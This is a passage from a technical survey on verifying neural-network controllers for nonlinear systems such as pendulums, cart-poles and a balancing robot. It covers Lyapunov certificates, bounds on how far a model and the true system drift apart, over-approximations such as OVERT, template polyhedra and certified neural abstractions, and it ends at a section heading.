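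The pendulum's sine is not a polynomial, so *Stability of Non-linear Neural Feedback Loops using Sum of Squares* (2022) bounds θ − sin θ by a sector, as Yin and colleagues do, for the same pendulum with a torque limit of 1. It finds a Lyapunov function of degree four for angles within 0.3 and velocities within 1.4. Because the sector contains the true sine, the proof also holds for the pendulum with the original sine term.

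*Rational Neural Network Controllers* (2023) treats sin θ and cos θ as additional state variables, so it doesn't need to bound the sine. In continuous time, their rates of change are cos θ and −sin θ, each multiplied by the angular velocity, so all the equations become polynomial without any error. The study looks for a policy that recovers from every starting state. Such a policy is conceivable for its pendulum, where the maximum torque of 1 exceeds gravity's largest torque of 0.74, but in the Gym pendulum the maximum torque is only 40% of gravity's largest torque. The substitution also doesn't carry over to a discrete-time model, because the sine of the next angle is not a polynomial in the current sine, cosine and velocity.

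The third way is to replace sin θ with the first few terms of its Taylor series. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, did this for a cart-pole, using the terms up to degree five, and used the certified region to keep a learned policy safe. Inside the region, a linear policy keeps the pole up indefinitely. Before each action of the learned policy, a program simulates taking that action and then switching to a backup policy. It permits the action only if the backup could bring the cart-pole into the region within 100 steps without the pole ever leaning more than 0.15 radians. Otherwise the backup acts at once.

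In the experiments, the network was supposed to move the cart to the right. It had trained on runs of 200 steps and was safe on runs of that length even without the guard. On runs of 1,000 steps, the unguarded network was almost never in a safe state, while the guarded system was safe throughout. A version of the guard that used only the certified region, without simulated recovery towards it, was also safe but hardly moved the cart, which suggests that the region was small.

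Bastani concedes that the guarantee does not hold for equations that aren't polynomial, but argues that the approximation is accurate enough in practice. He is very probably right, since the polynomial differs from the sine by less than a billionth at 0.15 radians. A proof would still need to bound the total approximation error and require V to decrease by more than that error could increase it.

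### A certificate tested on a robot

Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller*, applied sum-of-squares programming to a 14-centimetre-tall robot that balances on two wheels. The robot's state is its position, its tilt and their rates of change. The policy is a ReLU network with hidden layers of 18, 12 and 6 units, trained to imitate a predictive controller that was too slow for the robot's processor. Two more ReLUs clip the output to the motors' limit of 2 volts. Because of that limit, no policy can recover from every starting state, so they looked for a region of starting states from which their policy recovers.

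Detailleur and colleagues describe each ReLU exactly, using the same three conditions as *Reach-SDP*. With a solver, they found a suitable V and proved that one of its level sets is an inductive invariant from which every run converges. The calculation uses the linear model x' = Ax + Bu, which they obtained by linearising the robot's nonlinear equations at the upright position, but they present the result as a proof for the robot.

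Local stability carries over to those nonlinear equations by Simpson's theorem, because the linear model and the ReLU network together form a piecewise-linear loop that converges from all nearby starts. The certified region doesn't carry over, because nobody has bounded the remainder inside it. The remainder is probably small, though. Detailleur and colleagues print the matrix of an ellipsoid that contains the region, and from that matrix we can calculate that tilts in the region are less than 7 degrees and positions are within about 1.6 centimetres of the target. At 7 degrees the sine differs from the angle by a quarter of a percent.

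The hardware departs further from the model. The gears have some play, which the model leaves out. The motors also ignore voltages below about 0.625 volts, give or take 0.1, and the software compensates by adding that amount to every command. If it adds slightly too much, even the smallest correction produces a noticeable push. This push does not shrink near the equilibrium, so the indirect method no longer applies, and the real robot may keep rocking a little instead of settling.

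Detailleur and colleagues tested the network against a linear policy in five runs of each of two tasks, and each run started inside the certified region. The robot stayed up throughout. When it had to stand still, its typical distance from the target was 1.7 centimetres with the network and 2.8 with the linear policy, though it tilted somewhat more with the network. The robot strayed as far as 4.6 centimetres under the network, which is far outside the certified region, although no run of the model that starts in that region can leave it. The robot recovered, but the proof doesn't explain why, because it covers neither the disturbances that pushed the robot out nor the states from which it came back.

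## How fast do the two systems drift apart, and which verdicts survive?

A region of attraction describes where a run ends up, whereas a safety proof usually concerns a specific limit and a specific number of steps. To apply such a proof to the original equations, we need to know how far apart the two systems can be at each step. This depends on the largest model error in a single step, ε, and on the closed loop's Lipschitz constant, L, which is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states.

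Let G compute one step of the linear closed loop and F one step of the original. Both start from the same state. After n steps they are at yₙ and xₙ, a distance dₙ apart. Then

dₙ₊₁ = |G(yₙ) − F(xₙ)| ≤ |G(yₙ) − G(xₙ)| + |G(xₙ) − F(xₙ)| ≤ L dₙ + ε

Each step stretches the old gap by at most L and adds a new error of at most ε. The gap is therefore at most ε after one step, ε(1 + L) after two, ε(1 + L + L²) after three, and in general

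dₙ ≤ ε(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1)

or nε if L is exactly 1. If L is below 1, the gap never exceeds ε/(1 − L), however long the run. *ATLAS* (2026), a paper on planning with learned models, proves the bound in this way.

For the pendulum, we set ε to 0.0045, roughly the velocity error per step in the runs that Akintunde and colleagues published. This gives the following bound on the gap.

| L | 8 steps | 20 steps | 200 steps |
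|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.026 | 0.040 | 0.045 |
| 1 | 0.036 | 0.090 | 0.90 |
| 1.1 | 0.051 | 0.26 | 8.5 million |

With L = 1.1, making the model finer soon becomes impractical, because halving ε keeps the bound below a given level for only about seven more steps. Keeping the bound as low over a full episode of 200 steps as it was at 20 would require a model 33 million times more accurate.

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove the same bound for environments that involve chance, where the gap is a distance between two probability distributions. They also show that L can be the smaller of the two systems' constants. To use the original system's constant, one compares both next states with F(yₙ) instead of G(xₙ). The error bound then has to hold only at states the model visits, which the verifier has already computed. The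 bound can't be improved in general, because the gap is exactly as large as the formula allows when the model is x' = 1.1x and the original is x' = 1.1x + 0.0045.

### L depends on the policy and on the measure of distance

The theorem of Asadi and colleagues assumes a fixed sequence of actions, the same for both systems. In a closed loop the policy sees slightly different states in the two systems and may choose different actions, so L has to describe the policy and environment together. A general estimate, which *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) derives, is

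L ≤ L_env × (1 + L_policy)

where L_env is the environment's constant with respect to state and action, and L_policy is the policy's own constant. For the tangent model of the pendulum with a = −10θ − 2v, these are 1.48 and 10.2, which gives L ≤ 16.6. With ε = 0.0045 the bound passes 1 radian at the third step. The estimate is so poor because it has to allow for a policy that pushes the rod the wrong way. Calculated directly from the loop's matrix, L is 1.30.

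Even 1.30 is above 1, although this loop is stable and its deviations eventually shrink by 16% per step. This happens because Euclidean distance gives a radian of angle the same weight as a radian per second of velocity. Two rods that start at rest, 0.1 radians apart, are 0.122 apart by this measure one step later. The gap in angle has begun to close, but the policy has given the rods different velocities, which add to the distance. The bound compounds this temporary growth at every step and reaches 2.8 after 20 steps, which is too large to be useful.

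The remedy is to measure distance differently. For this loop, one can use

√(θ² + 0.35θv + 0.0467v²)

where θ and v are the differences in angle and velocity. In the tangent model, every step multiplies this distance by exactly 0.837. An error of 0.0045 in the velocity, with its effect on the angle, amounts to 0.00116 on the new scale, so the gap never exceeds 0.00116/(1 − 0.837), or about 0.0071. Converted back, this means that the angles never differ by more than 0.012 radians. (Adding up the effect of each error on all later steps gives a still better figure of 0.0061.)

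Designers of predictive controllers have the same problem, since the real system drifts away from the planned run. *A computationally efficient robust model predictive control framework for uncertain nonlinear systems* (2019) notes that margins based on a plain Lipschitz constant are simple to compute but become very conservative over long horizons. A common alternative is an incremental Lyapunov function, which measures the distance between two runs and shrinks by a fixed factor at every step. *A Constraint-Tightening Approach to Nonlinear Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2019) requires only that such a function exists and that the designer knows its rate of shrinking and the factors for converting it to ordinary distance.

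For a robot that balances on two wheels, *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) measures the gap between the two systems with an ellipsoidal distance. Each step multiplies the gap by 0.815 and adds the one-step error, so the gap never exceeds 5.4 times that error. The factor 0.815 is a design choice, and a semidefinite program then looks for a feedback rule and an ellipsoid that achieve it.

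### From a bound to a proof

To use the bound in a proof, one enlarges the unsafe set by the largest possible gap and verifies the model against the larger set. If the model's runs avoid the larger set, the original system's runs avoid the real unsafe set. If the property requires reaching a goal, one shrinks the goal by the same amount.

Suppose the rod must stay within 0.5 radians of upright and L is 1.1. The verifier then has to show that the model stays within 0.45 radians at step 8 and within 0.24 at step 20. At step 27, after 1.35 seconds, the bound passes 0.5, and the verifier can no longer use the model to prove anything about the original.

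The policy a = −10θ − 2v does much better because the gap between the two systems always stays small. From the starting box of the pendulum's safety property (angles up to 0.05 and velocities up to 0.1), the angle in the tangent model never exceeds 0.0516, so the original angle never exceeds 0.064. This bound also keeps the original run in the region where the argument applies, because the tangent model's velocity error stays below 0.0045 for angles up to 0.33 radians and the policy never requires more torque than the motor can supply. The property therefore holds for the original nonlinear pendulum over 200 steps and over any longer run.

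The enlargement can differ between constraints. In *Dynamic Constraint Tightening for Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Racing via Contraction Analysis* (2026), a racing car's controller calculates the size of the gap along the planned route and tightens each constraint by that size multiplied by the constraint's own constant. The calculation also allows for errors that grow as the car departs from the plan. These errors weaken the feedback's ability to close the gap, and if they cancelled it entirely, the gap could grow without limit.

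A trained model usually comes with an average error, which can't replace ε because it doesn't limit the error at the worst state. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from an average training error, and its proof has to single out the runs in which the error stays below some threshold at every step. There may be few or no such runs even when the average is small. With an average of 0.001, the error could still exceed 0.0045 on 22% of the sampled steps, which is enough that every run of five steps could contain one of them. The average also covers only the states visited during data collection, and the policy under verification may visit others.

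*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses a trained network's Lipschitz constant to derive conditions under which the network's error stays below a chosen bound throughout a closed and bounded region. The network imitates a controller, whose safety guarantees then transfer to the network. An environment model needs the same kind of bound.

### Which verdicts carry over

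The next table lists what each of four verdicts about the model implies about the original system. A plain approximation is one that may err in either direction, such as the tangent model or a trained network. The entries for an over-approximation assume that the original run stays where the model's bounds hold.

| Verdict about the model | Plain approximation with error at most ε | Over-approximation |
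|---|---|---|
| Safe for n steps | Holds if the model avoids the unsafe set enlarged by the gap | Holds |
| Unsafe, with a trace | Open until a replay confirms it, or if the trace ends deeper in the unsafe set than the gap, it holds | Open until a replay confirms it |
| Safe for ever, by an invariant | Holds if every next state is more than ε inside the invariant | Holds |
| Never reaches the goal, by a lasso | Open; needs a separate argument | Open; needs a separate argument |

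An unsafe verdict comes with a trace, the list of states and actions along the failing run. Since the trace begins at a permitted initial state, the original nonlinear equations can be simulated from the same state, with the policy choosing each action anew. If that run becomes unsafe, the fault is real, however inaccurate the linearised model is. If it stays safe, the question remains open, because a nearby initial state may still lead to failure.

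Replaying the printed actions is a slightly different test. *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2025) explains that when both systems receive the same input, the policy does not affect how the gap grows, so only the environment's own constant counts. This helps if the environment is calm and hurts if the policy was stabilising an unstable system, as it does with the upright rod. Rounding in the printed trace also makes the two starting states differ. *Heterogeneous Interaction Modeling With Reduced Accumulated Error for Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction* (2024) accounts for such a difference by adding Lⁿ times the initial gap to the bound. For values printed to three decimals and L = 1.1, this adds about 0.001 per value after eight steps.

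If every next state in the model lies more than ε inside the invariant's boundary, the original system also stays inside the invariant forever.

The ellipse V ≤ 0.098 found earlier for the tangent loop has enough margin to absorb a velocity error of 0.0045, because from its boundary V falls by at least 0.0032 per step and the error can raise it by at most 0.0030. With an error of 0.005 this comparison would fail. In the distance that shrinks by a factor of 0.837 per step, a set of radius r remains invariant under an error of ε if 0.837r + ε ≤ r, so r must be at least ε/(1 − 0.837), which is also the permanent bound on the gap. A smaller set around the equilibrium cannot have the necessary margin, even though it is invariant under the model.

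A constant error also rules out a proof that the system converges to a single point, because close to that point V falls by less than the error can raise it. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) requires V to fall under every permitted disturbance and lets the largest disturbance depend on the state. The tangent model's error fits this description well because it vanishes at the equilibrium, whereas the error of a trained sine network generally doesn't vanish there. The proof must also account for sensor errors. For linear loops, *A Simple and Efficient Tube-based Robust Output Feedback Model Predictive Control Scheme* (2019) combines them with disturbances and computes a set that the total error never leaves.

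A lasso requires a run to return to exactly the same state, and no error bound above zero can guarantee that the original run does so. For example, a policy might try to swing a rod up by pushing in the direction of motion, a = 2v. In the model, a rod that hangs straight down at rest receives no torque, so its next state equals its present one and it never reaches upright. If a slight imbalance in the real rod adds 0.0001 to its velocity at each step, the rod begins to move, the policy amplifies the swings by about 14% per step at first, and the rod eventually goes over the top.

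With a = −2v the model gives the same lasso, but here the verdict also holds for the nonlinear system. This policy damps the swings, and near the bottom the deviations follow the same matrix as in the balancing example. With an error of 0.0045, the rod therefore stays within about 0.012 radians of hanging, far from upright. An invariant that contains the run and excludes the goal proves this. Hosseini and colleagues also list invariants as a way to refute "eventually" properties, and for a nonlinear system an invariant seems a better choice than a lasso.

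A lasso found in an over-approximation may not exist in the original system, because the extra runs the over-approximation allows may include returns that the original system never makes. Hosseini and colleagues use the lasso search only with exact MILP constraints for the network, since rough bounds on the reachable sets could produce a false lasso.

Their algorithm as printed has a related fault even with exact constraints. It reports a lasso when the set of states reachable at one step overlaps the set reachable at an earlier step, but the shared state may belong to two different runs. For example, if x' = x + 0.5, x starts between 0 and 1, and the goal is x ≥ 10, the states after one step lie between 0.5 and 1.5. This range overlaps the initial set, so the algorithm would report that some run never reaches 10, although every run does. Their written definition correctly requires a single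 run to return to its own earlier state, and the program may implement that. The difference could matter for their pendulum experiments, where the rod starts in an uncertain position.

### The keep-close method

So far the policy has been the same in both systems. *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach* (Zenati, Aouf and colleagues, 2023) compares a nonlinear system under a neural network with a linear reference model under its own trusted controller. A single bound then covers the change in both environment and policy.

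They write an equation for the gap between the two systems, which starts at zero because both begin in the same state. The difference between the two controllers' actions consists of two parts. One is the network's response to the gap itself, which depends on the slopes of the network. The other is the training error, meaning the difference between the network and the trusted controller at the reference state. They describe the training error and the environment's nonlinearity by quadratic constraints, much as Yin and colleagues do for the pendulum, and a solver looks for the smallest factor γ that satisfies

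‖y − yᵣ‖ ≤ γ √(‖y‖² + ‖yᵣ‖²)

Here y is the output of the nonlinear system, yᵣ is the output of the reference model, and ‖y‖ is the square root of the integral of y² over the whole run.

Their main example is a robot arm with one joint. Its angular acceleration is −10 sin θ − 2ω + τ, where ω is the angular velocity and τ the torque from a small network. The reference model's acceleration is −9θᵣ − 6ωᵣ + 9r, where r is the angle the arm should move to. For angles up to a right angle, θ − sin θ lies between 0 and 0.364θ, and the network's torque is within 0.2 of the ideal controller's. The solver returned a bound of γ = 0.05669 on the ratio. The ratio peaked at about 0.045 in a simulation with a periodic command and about 0.051 in one without, so the bound is fairly tight.

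A fixed limit of 0.2 on the training error does not justify the calculated result. If the reference angle stays at zero but the network applies a torque of 0.2 for a while, the arm moves and the ratio is 1. The training error would have to go to zero with the reference angle. One equation in the derivation also contains −9θ where the arm's equation gives −10θ, and if this is more than a misprint, the calculated figure applies to a slightly different arm.

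For a safety proof, the larger difficulty is that γ limits the gap summed over time, not the gap at each moment. Zenati and colleagues use γ to derive that ‖θ − θᵣ‖ is less than 0.1202 times ‖θᵣ‖. If the reference stays at 0.5 radians for ten seconds, this inequality allows the arm to be 0.5 radians away from it for about 0.14 seconds. Enlarging an unsafe set by 12% of the reference angle is therefore not enough to prove the arm safe. Zenati and colleagues prove a second theorem that limits the largest gap at any moment, as a safety proof requires, but their software could not compute that bound, so they give no value for the arm.

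## How can a linear model be built so that a proof carries over?

A linear model can be built to include its error by giving, for each state and action, a set of next states that is certain to contain the true one. The model's runs then include every run of the original system, so a proof that the model is safe also holds for the original, with no need to calculate separately how far the two drift apart. However, the sets may grow so large that no proof succeeds.

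### The inclusion argument

In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) apply the requirement to groups of states. An environment abstraction takes a group of states and an action and returns a second group, which must contain the true next state of every state in the first.

This is enough because every run of the original system is also a run of the model. The run starts in a state that the model allows as an initial state. The policy sees the same state in both systems and chooses the same action, and the true next state is among those the model allows. The same holds at every later step. So if no run of the model is unsafe, no run of the original system is either. *Neural Abstractions* (Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe, 2022) proves the counterpart for continuous time, where the model bounds the rate of change instead of the next state.

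An unsafe run of the model doesn't prove that the nonlinear system is unsafe, because the system may have no such run. An over-approximation can still prove a fault if all of its runs have that fault. Sidrane and colleagues used their program OVERT to compute where a simulated car could be during ten steps under three policies. The computed positions never overlapped the goal area, so the car misses the goal during those steps from every permitted start.

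Most bounds hold only on a limited domain, such as a range of angles, so the proof must also show that the system stays within that domain. Checking this for the model is enough, because the model's states include the original system's state.

Leaving out this check is dangerous in a MILP. If the encoding simply contains the constraint θ ≤ π/8, it excludes every run that passes π/8. The solver may then report that the system is safe only because the encoding has excluded the unsafe runs. The simplest remedy is to count leaving the domain as unsafe. The theorem of Abate and colleagues needs the same precaution, since they define a run as staying inside the region of interest.

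### A band for the sine

On the interval from 0 to π/8 (22.5 degrees), the sine curve bends downwards. It therefore lies above the chord that joins its two end points and below its tangent at 0:

0.9745θ ≤ sin θ ≤ θ

In the MILP, a new variable s replaces the sine:

v' = v + 0.75s + 0.15a

0.9745θ ≤ s ≤ θ

The solver may choose any s that satisfies these constraints. Because they are linear, this band needs no switch. It is widest at π/8, where s has a range of 0.0100 and v' a range of 0.0075.

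To narrow the band, one can divide the interval into cells and draw a chord in each. On a cell of width h, the distance between chord and curve is at most

h²M/8

where M is the largest absolute value of the second derivative on the cell. For the sine between 0 and π/8, M is sin(π/8), or 0.383. A single cell gives a bound of 0.0074, and two equal cells give 0.0018. (The real error of the single chord is only 0.0038, because the curve bends that strongly only at the far end.) Halving the cells divides the bound by four.

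Suppose the rod is at rest somewhere between 0 and π/8, and the motor pushes it back with the full torque of 2. The claim is that after one step the rod moves towards upright at at least 0.01 radians per second. This is true, since even at π/8 the original equations give v' = −0.0130. But the band with one cell allows s = 0.3927 there, which gives v' = −0.0055, so the solver reports a counterexample. Replaying it in the original equations shows that it is spurious. With two cells, s is at most 0.0018 above the chord, so v' is at most −0.0116 and the solver proves the claim.

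The cells require switches to select which chord applies. The usual encoding has one switch per cell, requires exactly one to be on, and uses big-M constraints to disable the chords of the other cells. The upper side of the band doesn't need switches in this interval, because every tangent lies above the whole curve and s can satisfy all the tangent constraints at once. The chords are lower bounds, but a chord extended beyond its own cell lies above the curve, so applying it there would exclude the true value of the sine.

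The 29 cells that keep the error below 0.006 around the full circle need 29 switches per step, or 5,800 for a 200-step episode. The pendulum encoding of Akintunde and colleagues needs about 246 per step, but it also covers the policy.

### A new tangent at every step

A fixed band has to cover every angle that the rod may ever reach. Conservative linearisation instead takes a new tangent at each step, at the centre of the current reachable set, and bounds the error over that set alone. By Taylor's theorem,

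sin θ = sin c + (θ − c) cos c − ½(θ − c)² sin z

where c is the centre and z is some angle between c and θ. The last term is the Lagrange remainder. Nobody knows z, so the program uses the largest size that the term can have over the set. If the rod is between 0.25 and 0.35 radians, the remainder is at most ½ × 0.05² × sin 0.35, or 0.0004. The fixed band from 0 to π/8 is 0.0077 wide at 0.3 radians.

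*Nonlinear Reachable Set Computation and Model Predictive Control for Safe Hypersonic Re-entry* (2024) describes how the program CORA does this. CORA computes the reachable set of the linear model, then computes the set of possible errors, and adds every possible error to every state in the reachable set.

Bounding the error requires the reachable set, and computing the reachable set requires the error. In discrete time the two can be computed in turn because, as *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) explains, the set at each step depends only on the sets and errors of earlier steps. In continuous time the state also moves between steps, and the error bound in *Computing finite abstractions with robustness margins via local reachable set over-approximation* (2015) holds only while the run stays inside an area chosen in advance. A program that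 uses such a bound has to check that the computed set stays inside the area. If it doesn't, the program can try again with a larger area or a shorter time step.

The remainder grows with the square of the set's width, so a set that is too wide gives a loose bound. *Set-Based Reachability for Low-Thrust Spacecraft in Two-Body and Cislunar Dynamical Systems* (2026) sets a tolerance for the remainder. If the remainder exceeds it, the program splits the set along the direction that contributes most to the error and repeats the calculation for both parts.

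Hybridisation divides the state space into regions before the analysis begins. Each region has its own affine formula and error bound, and a run that crosses into another region switches to that region's formula. Control theorists call the result a hybrid automaton and its regions modes. The error bounds apply throughout the divided space, but the model has no formula for a run that leaves that space.

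The difficulty is the number of regions. Ten slices per variable give 100 regions for the pendulum, 10,000 for a cart-pole and a trillion for a quadrotor with twelve state variables. According to Abate and colleagues, tools for hybrid automata rarely handle models with more than a hundred modes.

### OVERT

The equations of most machines contain several nonlinear terms, often nested or multiplied together. OVERT first splits them up so that each nonlinear step is a function of a single variable. For sin(x² + y − log z), it introduces separate variables for x², log z, the sum and the sine. It rewrites products using x × y = exp(log x + log y), after a shift that makes both factors positive. OVERT can therefore handle products such as those in the cart-pole's equations, but each logarithm and exponential adds another band.

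OVERT then divides each function's domain where its curvature changes sign. Where the curve bends upwards, chords give the upper bound and tangents the lower one, and where it bends downwards they swap roles. A numerical routine places the break points to minimise the area between bound and curve. If the routine places a chord badly, the bound is looser but still valid, because any chord of an upward-bending curve lies above it.

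Rounding errors could still invalidate the proof, so OVERT moves every bound slightly away from the curve. It also uses the solver's dual bound instead of the best value the solver found, because the dual bound is never above the true minimum when minimising or below the true maximum when maximising.

The number of pieces strongly affects how tight the bounds are. Sidrane and colleagues give bounds for a sine with two segments on each side of zero. At 1 radian these bounds allow values from 0.80 to 1.01, while the true value is 0.84. In their experiments they used enough segments to keep the relative error below 2%. Adding segments hardly slowed the solver, whose running time depended much more on the switches from the policy network.

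*Polyhedral Enclosures* bounds functions of several variables without breaking them up. Akinwande and colleagues define an enclosure on a grid of points, each with a lower and an upper value. A triangulation connects the points, and within each triangle (or its counterpart in higher dimensions) the lower and upper bounds are flat surfaces through those values. This method needs no intermediate bands, but the grid grows quickly with the number of variables in the function.

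OVERT needs a domain for the bounds at every step. It computes a box that contains all the states reachable in one step from the previous box, then constructs new bounds on the new box. No run can leave the domain, because each box contains every state the model can reach at that step.

The main pendulum test used different parameters from the Gym version and a policy with two hidden layers of 25 units. The rod starts between 1 and 1.2 radians with a velocity between 0 and 0.2, and its angle must stay above −0.2167 radians for 25 steps of 0.1 seconds. (That is 12.4 degrees, although the paper gives it as roughly 15.) OVERT proved this in 99 seconds by computing reachable sets, and in 77 seconds by using the solver only to check whether an unsafe state was reachable. The general solver dReal, which keeps the sine as it is, found no answer in 12 hours.

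Asking whether the system is safe, instead of computing its reachable set, made a far larger difference on a harder system, cutting the time from over 18 hours to under 9 minutes. That system was a cart on a spring with a rotating weight inside, and its policy had three hidden layers of 100 units. Computing a reachable set requires the exact maximum and minimum of each state variable, whereas one unsafe run, or a proof that none exists, settles the safety question.

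### How the uncertainty builds up

Sidrane and colleagues also ran the pendulum test with NNV, a tool that computes reachable sets for networks in closed loops. NNV finished in 483 seconds but could not prove the property. For the first 20 steps, its sets were up to 1,000 or 10,000 times as wide as OVERT's. By the last steps, they were around a million wide and no longer contained the true states, probably because of rounding errors. NNV did not yet support discrete-time systems, so Sidrane and colleagues added that feature themselves, and NNV's developers might have obtained better results.

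Sets can grow like this even without any model error. Take the tangent model of the pendulum with the policy a = −10θ − 2v, and suppose that after each step the verifier only keeps a box, with the largest angle R and the largest speed W. The next box is

R' = 0.9625R + 0.035W

W' = 0.75R + 0.7W

In the loop, the coefficient of θ is −0.75, because a rod that leans right gets pushed left. The box does not preserve this connection, so it contains states that lean right and already move left quickly, whether or not any run reaches them. The calculation has to allow for all of these states, so the box eventually grows by 4% per step, while real deviations shrink by 16%. From starting angles up to 0.05 and velocities up to 0.1, the largest angle in the box passes 0.5 after 60 steps, so the verifier cannot prove the pendulum's safety property over 200 steps, even though the true angle never exceeds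 0.0516. This overestimate is called the wrapping effect, and any error band for the sine adds to it at every step.

OVERT limits the effect by encoding several steps in one MILP and computing a box only at the end. In the example, encoding ten steps together shrinks the box to an angle of 0.020 and a velocity of 0.074. Repeating this every ten steps keeps the boxes small indefinitely. In OVERT's pendulum test, boxes computed after every step were too loose to prove the property, but calculations over blocks of five or ten steps succeeded. The blocks take longer to solve. For a larger pendulum policy, single steps took less than 4 minutes in total and blocks took just under 12 minutes.

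With conservative linearisation, the uncertainty also feeds on itself, because a wider set has a larger remainder, which makes the next set wider still. Suppose each step turns a set of radius r into one of radius

0.9r + 0.5r²

where the second term comes from the remainder. A set of radius 0.19 shrinks towards zero, but one of radius 0.21 keeps growing, and after enough steps it covers every state. The system is the same in both cases. Splitting the larger set into two halves of radius 0.105 solves the problem, since each half is small enough to shrink.

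Splitting also helps against the wrapping effect, although each part still grows by about 4% per step. Suppose the verifier in the pendulum example cuts the starting box into four slices per variable and follows the 16 smaller boxes separately. After ten steps, all of them lie within 0.033 in angle and 0.096 in velocity, which is inside the starting box. The same ten-step argument can therefore be repeated forever, and since the angle stays far below 0.5 throughout, the tangent model is safe for unlimited time. In a few preliminary runs with OVERT, Sidrane and colleagues split the initial set and obtained tighter sets. The parts are independent, so several processors can work on them at once.

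### Template polyhedra

Another remedy for the wrapping effect is to choose a better shape than a box. For the same pendulum loop, consider all states with

|θ| ≤ 0.106 and |v + 3.75θ| ≤ 0.288

Two well-chosen directions define a slanted parallelogram that contains the whole starting box. One step of the loop maps it into a copy of itself at least 7% smaller, so it is an inductive invariant. It is still invariant with the original sine, whose effect on the velocity differs from the tangent line's by less than 0.0002 at these angles. The torque stays below the limit of 2. Checking a single step therefore proves safety for unlimited time, without splitting the starting set.

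Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021), in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, use shapes of this kind, called template polyhedra. The user chooses a list of directions, such as θ and v + 3.75θ. At each step, a MILP solver finds how far the next states extend in each direction, and these limits define the new polyhedron. The program stops when the newest polyhedron lies within the union of the earlier ones, which may never happen. If it stops and no polyhedron contains a bad state, the policy is safe forever. If one does contain a bad state, the result is inconclusive, since that state may be reachable only in the model.

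A template can leave some variables unbounded. In one cruise-control example, a car follows another that drives at constant speed. Box templates were so loose that they included a crash. Octagons bounded the distance between the cars and excluded the crash, but they also bounded each car's position, which increases forever, so the program never found an invariant. A template that bounded the distance but not the positions succeeded.

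For nonlinear equations, Bacci and colleagues use interval arithmetic. They put a box around the variables in the nonlinear terms, cut it into cells and compute an interval of possible outputs for each cell. This gives a lookup table, and each row needs a binary variable in the MILP. They compute a new box from the current set at each step, so no run can leave the range the table covers. However, the template has to bound every variable that appears in a nonlinear term, or the box would be infinite.

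A lookup table is a crude replacement for the sine. At every angle in a cell, it allows any output in that cell's interval, so its error shrinks in proportion to the cell width, while a chord's error shrinks with the square of the width. Between 0 and π/8, a table needs 52 cells to match the error of one chord (0.0074) and 208 to match that of two (0.0018). But interval arithmetic handles almost any formula, including the quotients in the cart-pole's equations, without having to find where each term curves up or down.

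Bacci and colleagues trained several policies for each of three tasks and ran the verifier for up to 300 seconds per policy. Only the cart-pole needed a lookup table, because the other two environments are linear or piecewise linear.

| Task | Policies proved safe | Average steps until an invariant | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, boxes | 11 of 11 | 237 | 40 |
| Cruise control, exact sensors | 20 of 22 | 467 | 171 |
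| Cruise control, sensor error up to 0.05 | 5 of 22 | 226 | 124 |
| Cart-pole, steps of 0.001 seconds | 4 of 6 | 27 | 67 |
| Cart-pole, steps of 0.02 seconds | 3 of 6 | 100 | 174 |

The cart-pole template limits only the pole's angle and angular velocity, leaving the cart's position unbounded. Boxes and octagons over all four variables proved none of the six policies safe. The cruise-control results don't quite support Bacci and colleagues' conclusion that only a few policies remain safe when the sensors are slightly wrong. The method failed to prove seventeen policies safe, but it cannot show that any of them is unsafe, and the larger uncertainty also makes the sets looser.

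Bacci and Parker later treated the environment the same way for policies that choose their actions at random, including one for a modified Gym pendulum with three possible actions. From starting angles and velocities within 0.05 of zero, they proved that the probability of reaching a state from which the rod might not recover is at most 5.7% over six steps. The true probability may be much lower. The calculation took 71 minutes and produced a model with 14,726 abstract states, and attempts at a more precise result exceeded the three-hour limit.

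### Networks with a certified error

A ReLU network that imitates the environment can also serve as an over-approximation, provided someone proves a bound on its worst error. Abate and colleagues call such a network with its bound a neural abstraction. If N is the network and f the true rule, the bound must satisfy

|f(x) − N(x)| ≤ ε for every x in the region of interest

and the model then allows every rate of change within ε of N(x). This is what the trained pendulum models of Akintunde and colleagues lacked. With a certified ε for each component of the next state, their encoding would need only one extra variable per component, limited to the range from −ε to ε, and its safety proofs would hold for the original equations as long as the rod stayed in the region.

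A learner and a certifier alternate to produce the abstraction. The learner trains the network on sample points, then the certifier searches the entire region for a state where the error exceeds ε. If it finds one, the learner adds that state and some nearby points to the training data and trains again. The certifier in this study is dReal, an SMT solver that handles sines, exponentials and roots directly. SMT solvers decide whether any values satisfy a logical formula with numerical constraints.

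The finished network divides the region into polygons, each with its own affine formula, so it is also a hybridisation. Training determines the division, which needs far fewer pieces than a regular grid. Abate and colleagues translated each network into a hybrid automaton and computed its reachable sets with SpaceEx, a tool for automata with affine rules. They compared this method with Flow*, which approximates the original equations by polynomials of high degree. The times for their method include training and certification.

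| System | Regions | Neural abstraction (seconds) | Flow* (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 8 | 215 | 1.3 |
| Steam governor | 29 | 219 | 62 |
| Nested exponential | 12 | 308 | No proof; error grew too large after 1,034 |
| Water tank | 6 | 49 | No proof |
| Square root | 12 | 19 | No proof |
| Cube root | 32 | 59 | No proof |

Abate and colleagues describe the performance as comparable on ordinary systems. Flow* was 165 times faster on the jet engine and 3.5 times faster on the steam governor, so the method's advantage over Flow* is mainly on the systems that Flow* couldn't handle. The last three systems contain roots, whose slope is infinite at zero, and Flow* needs derivatives. The certifier only compares values of f and N, so it still works where the slope is infinite.

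These systems have at most three variables, and none includes a policy network. The networks that approximate the equations have 10 to 28 units. Certification took most of the time.

### Certified first-order models

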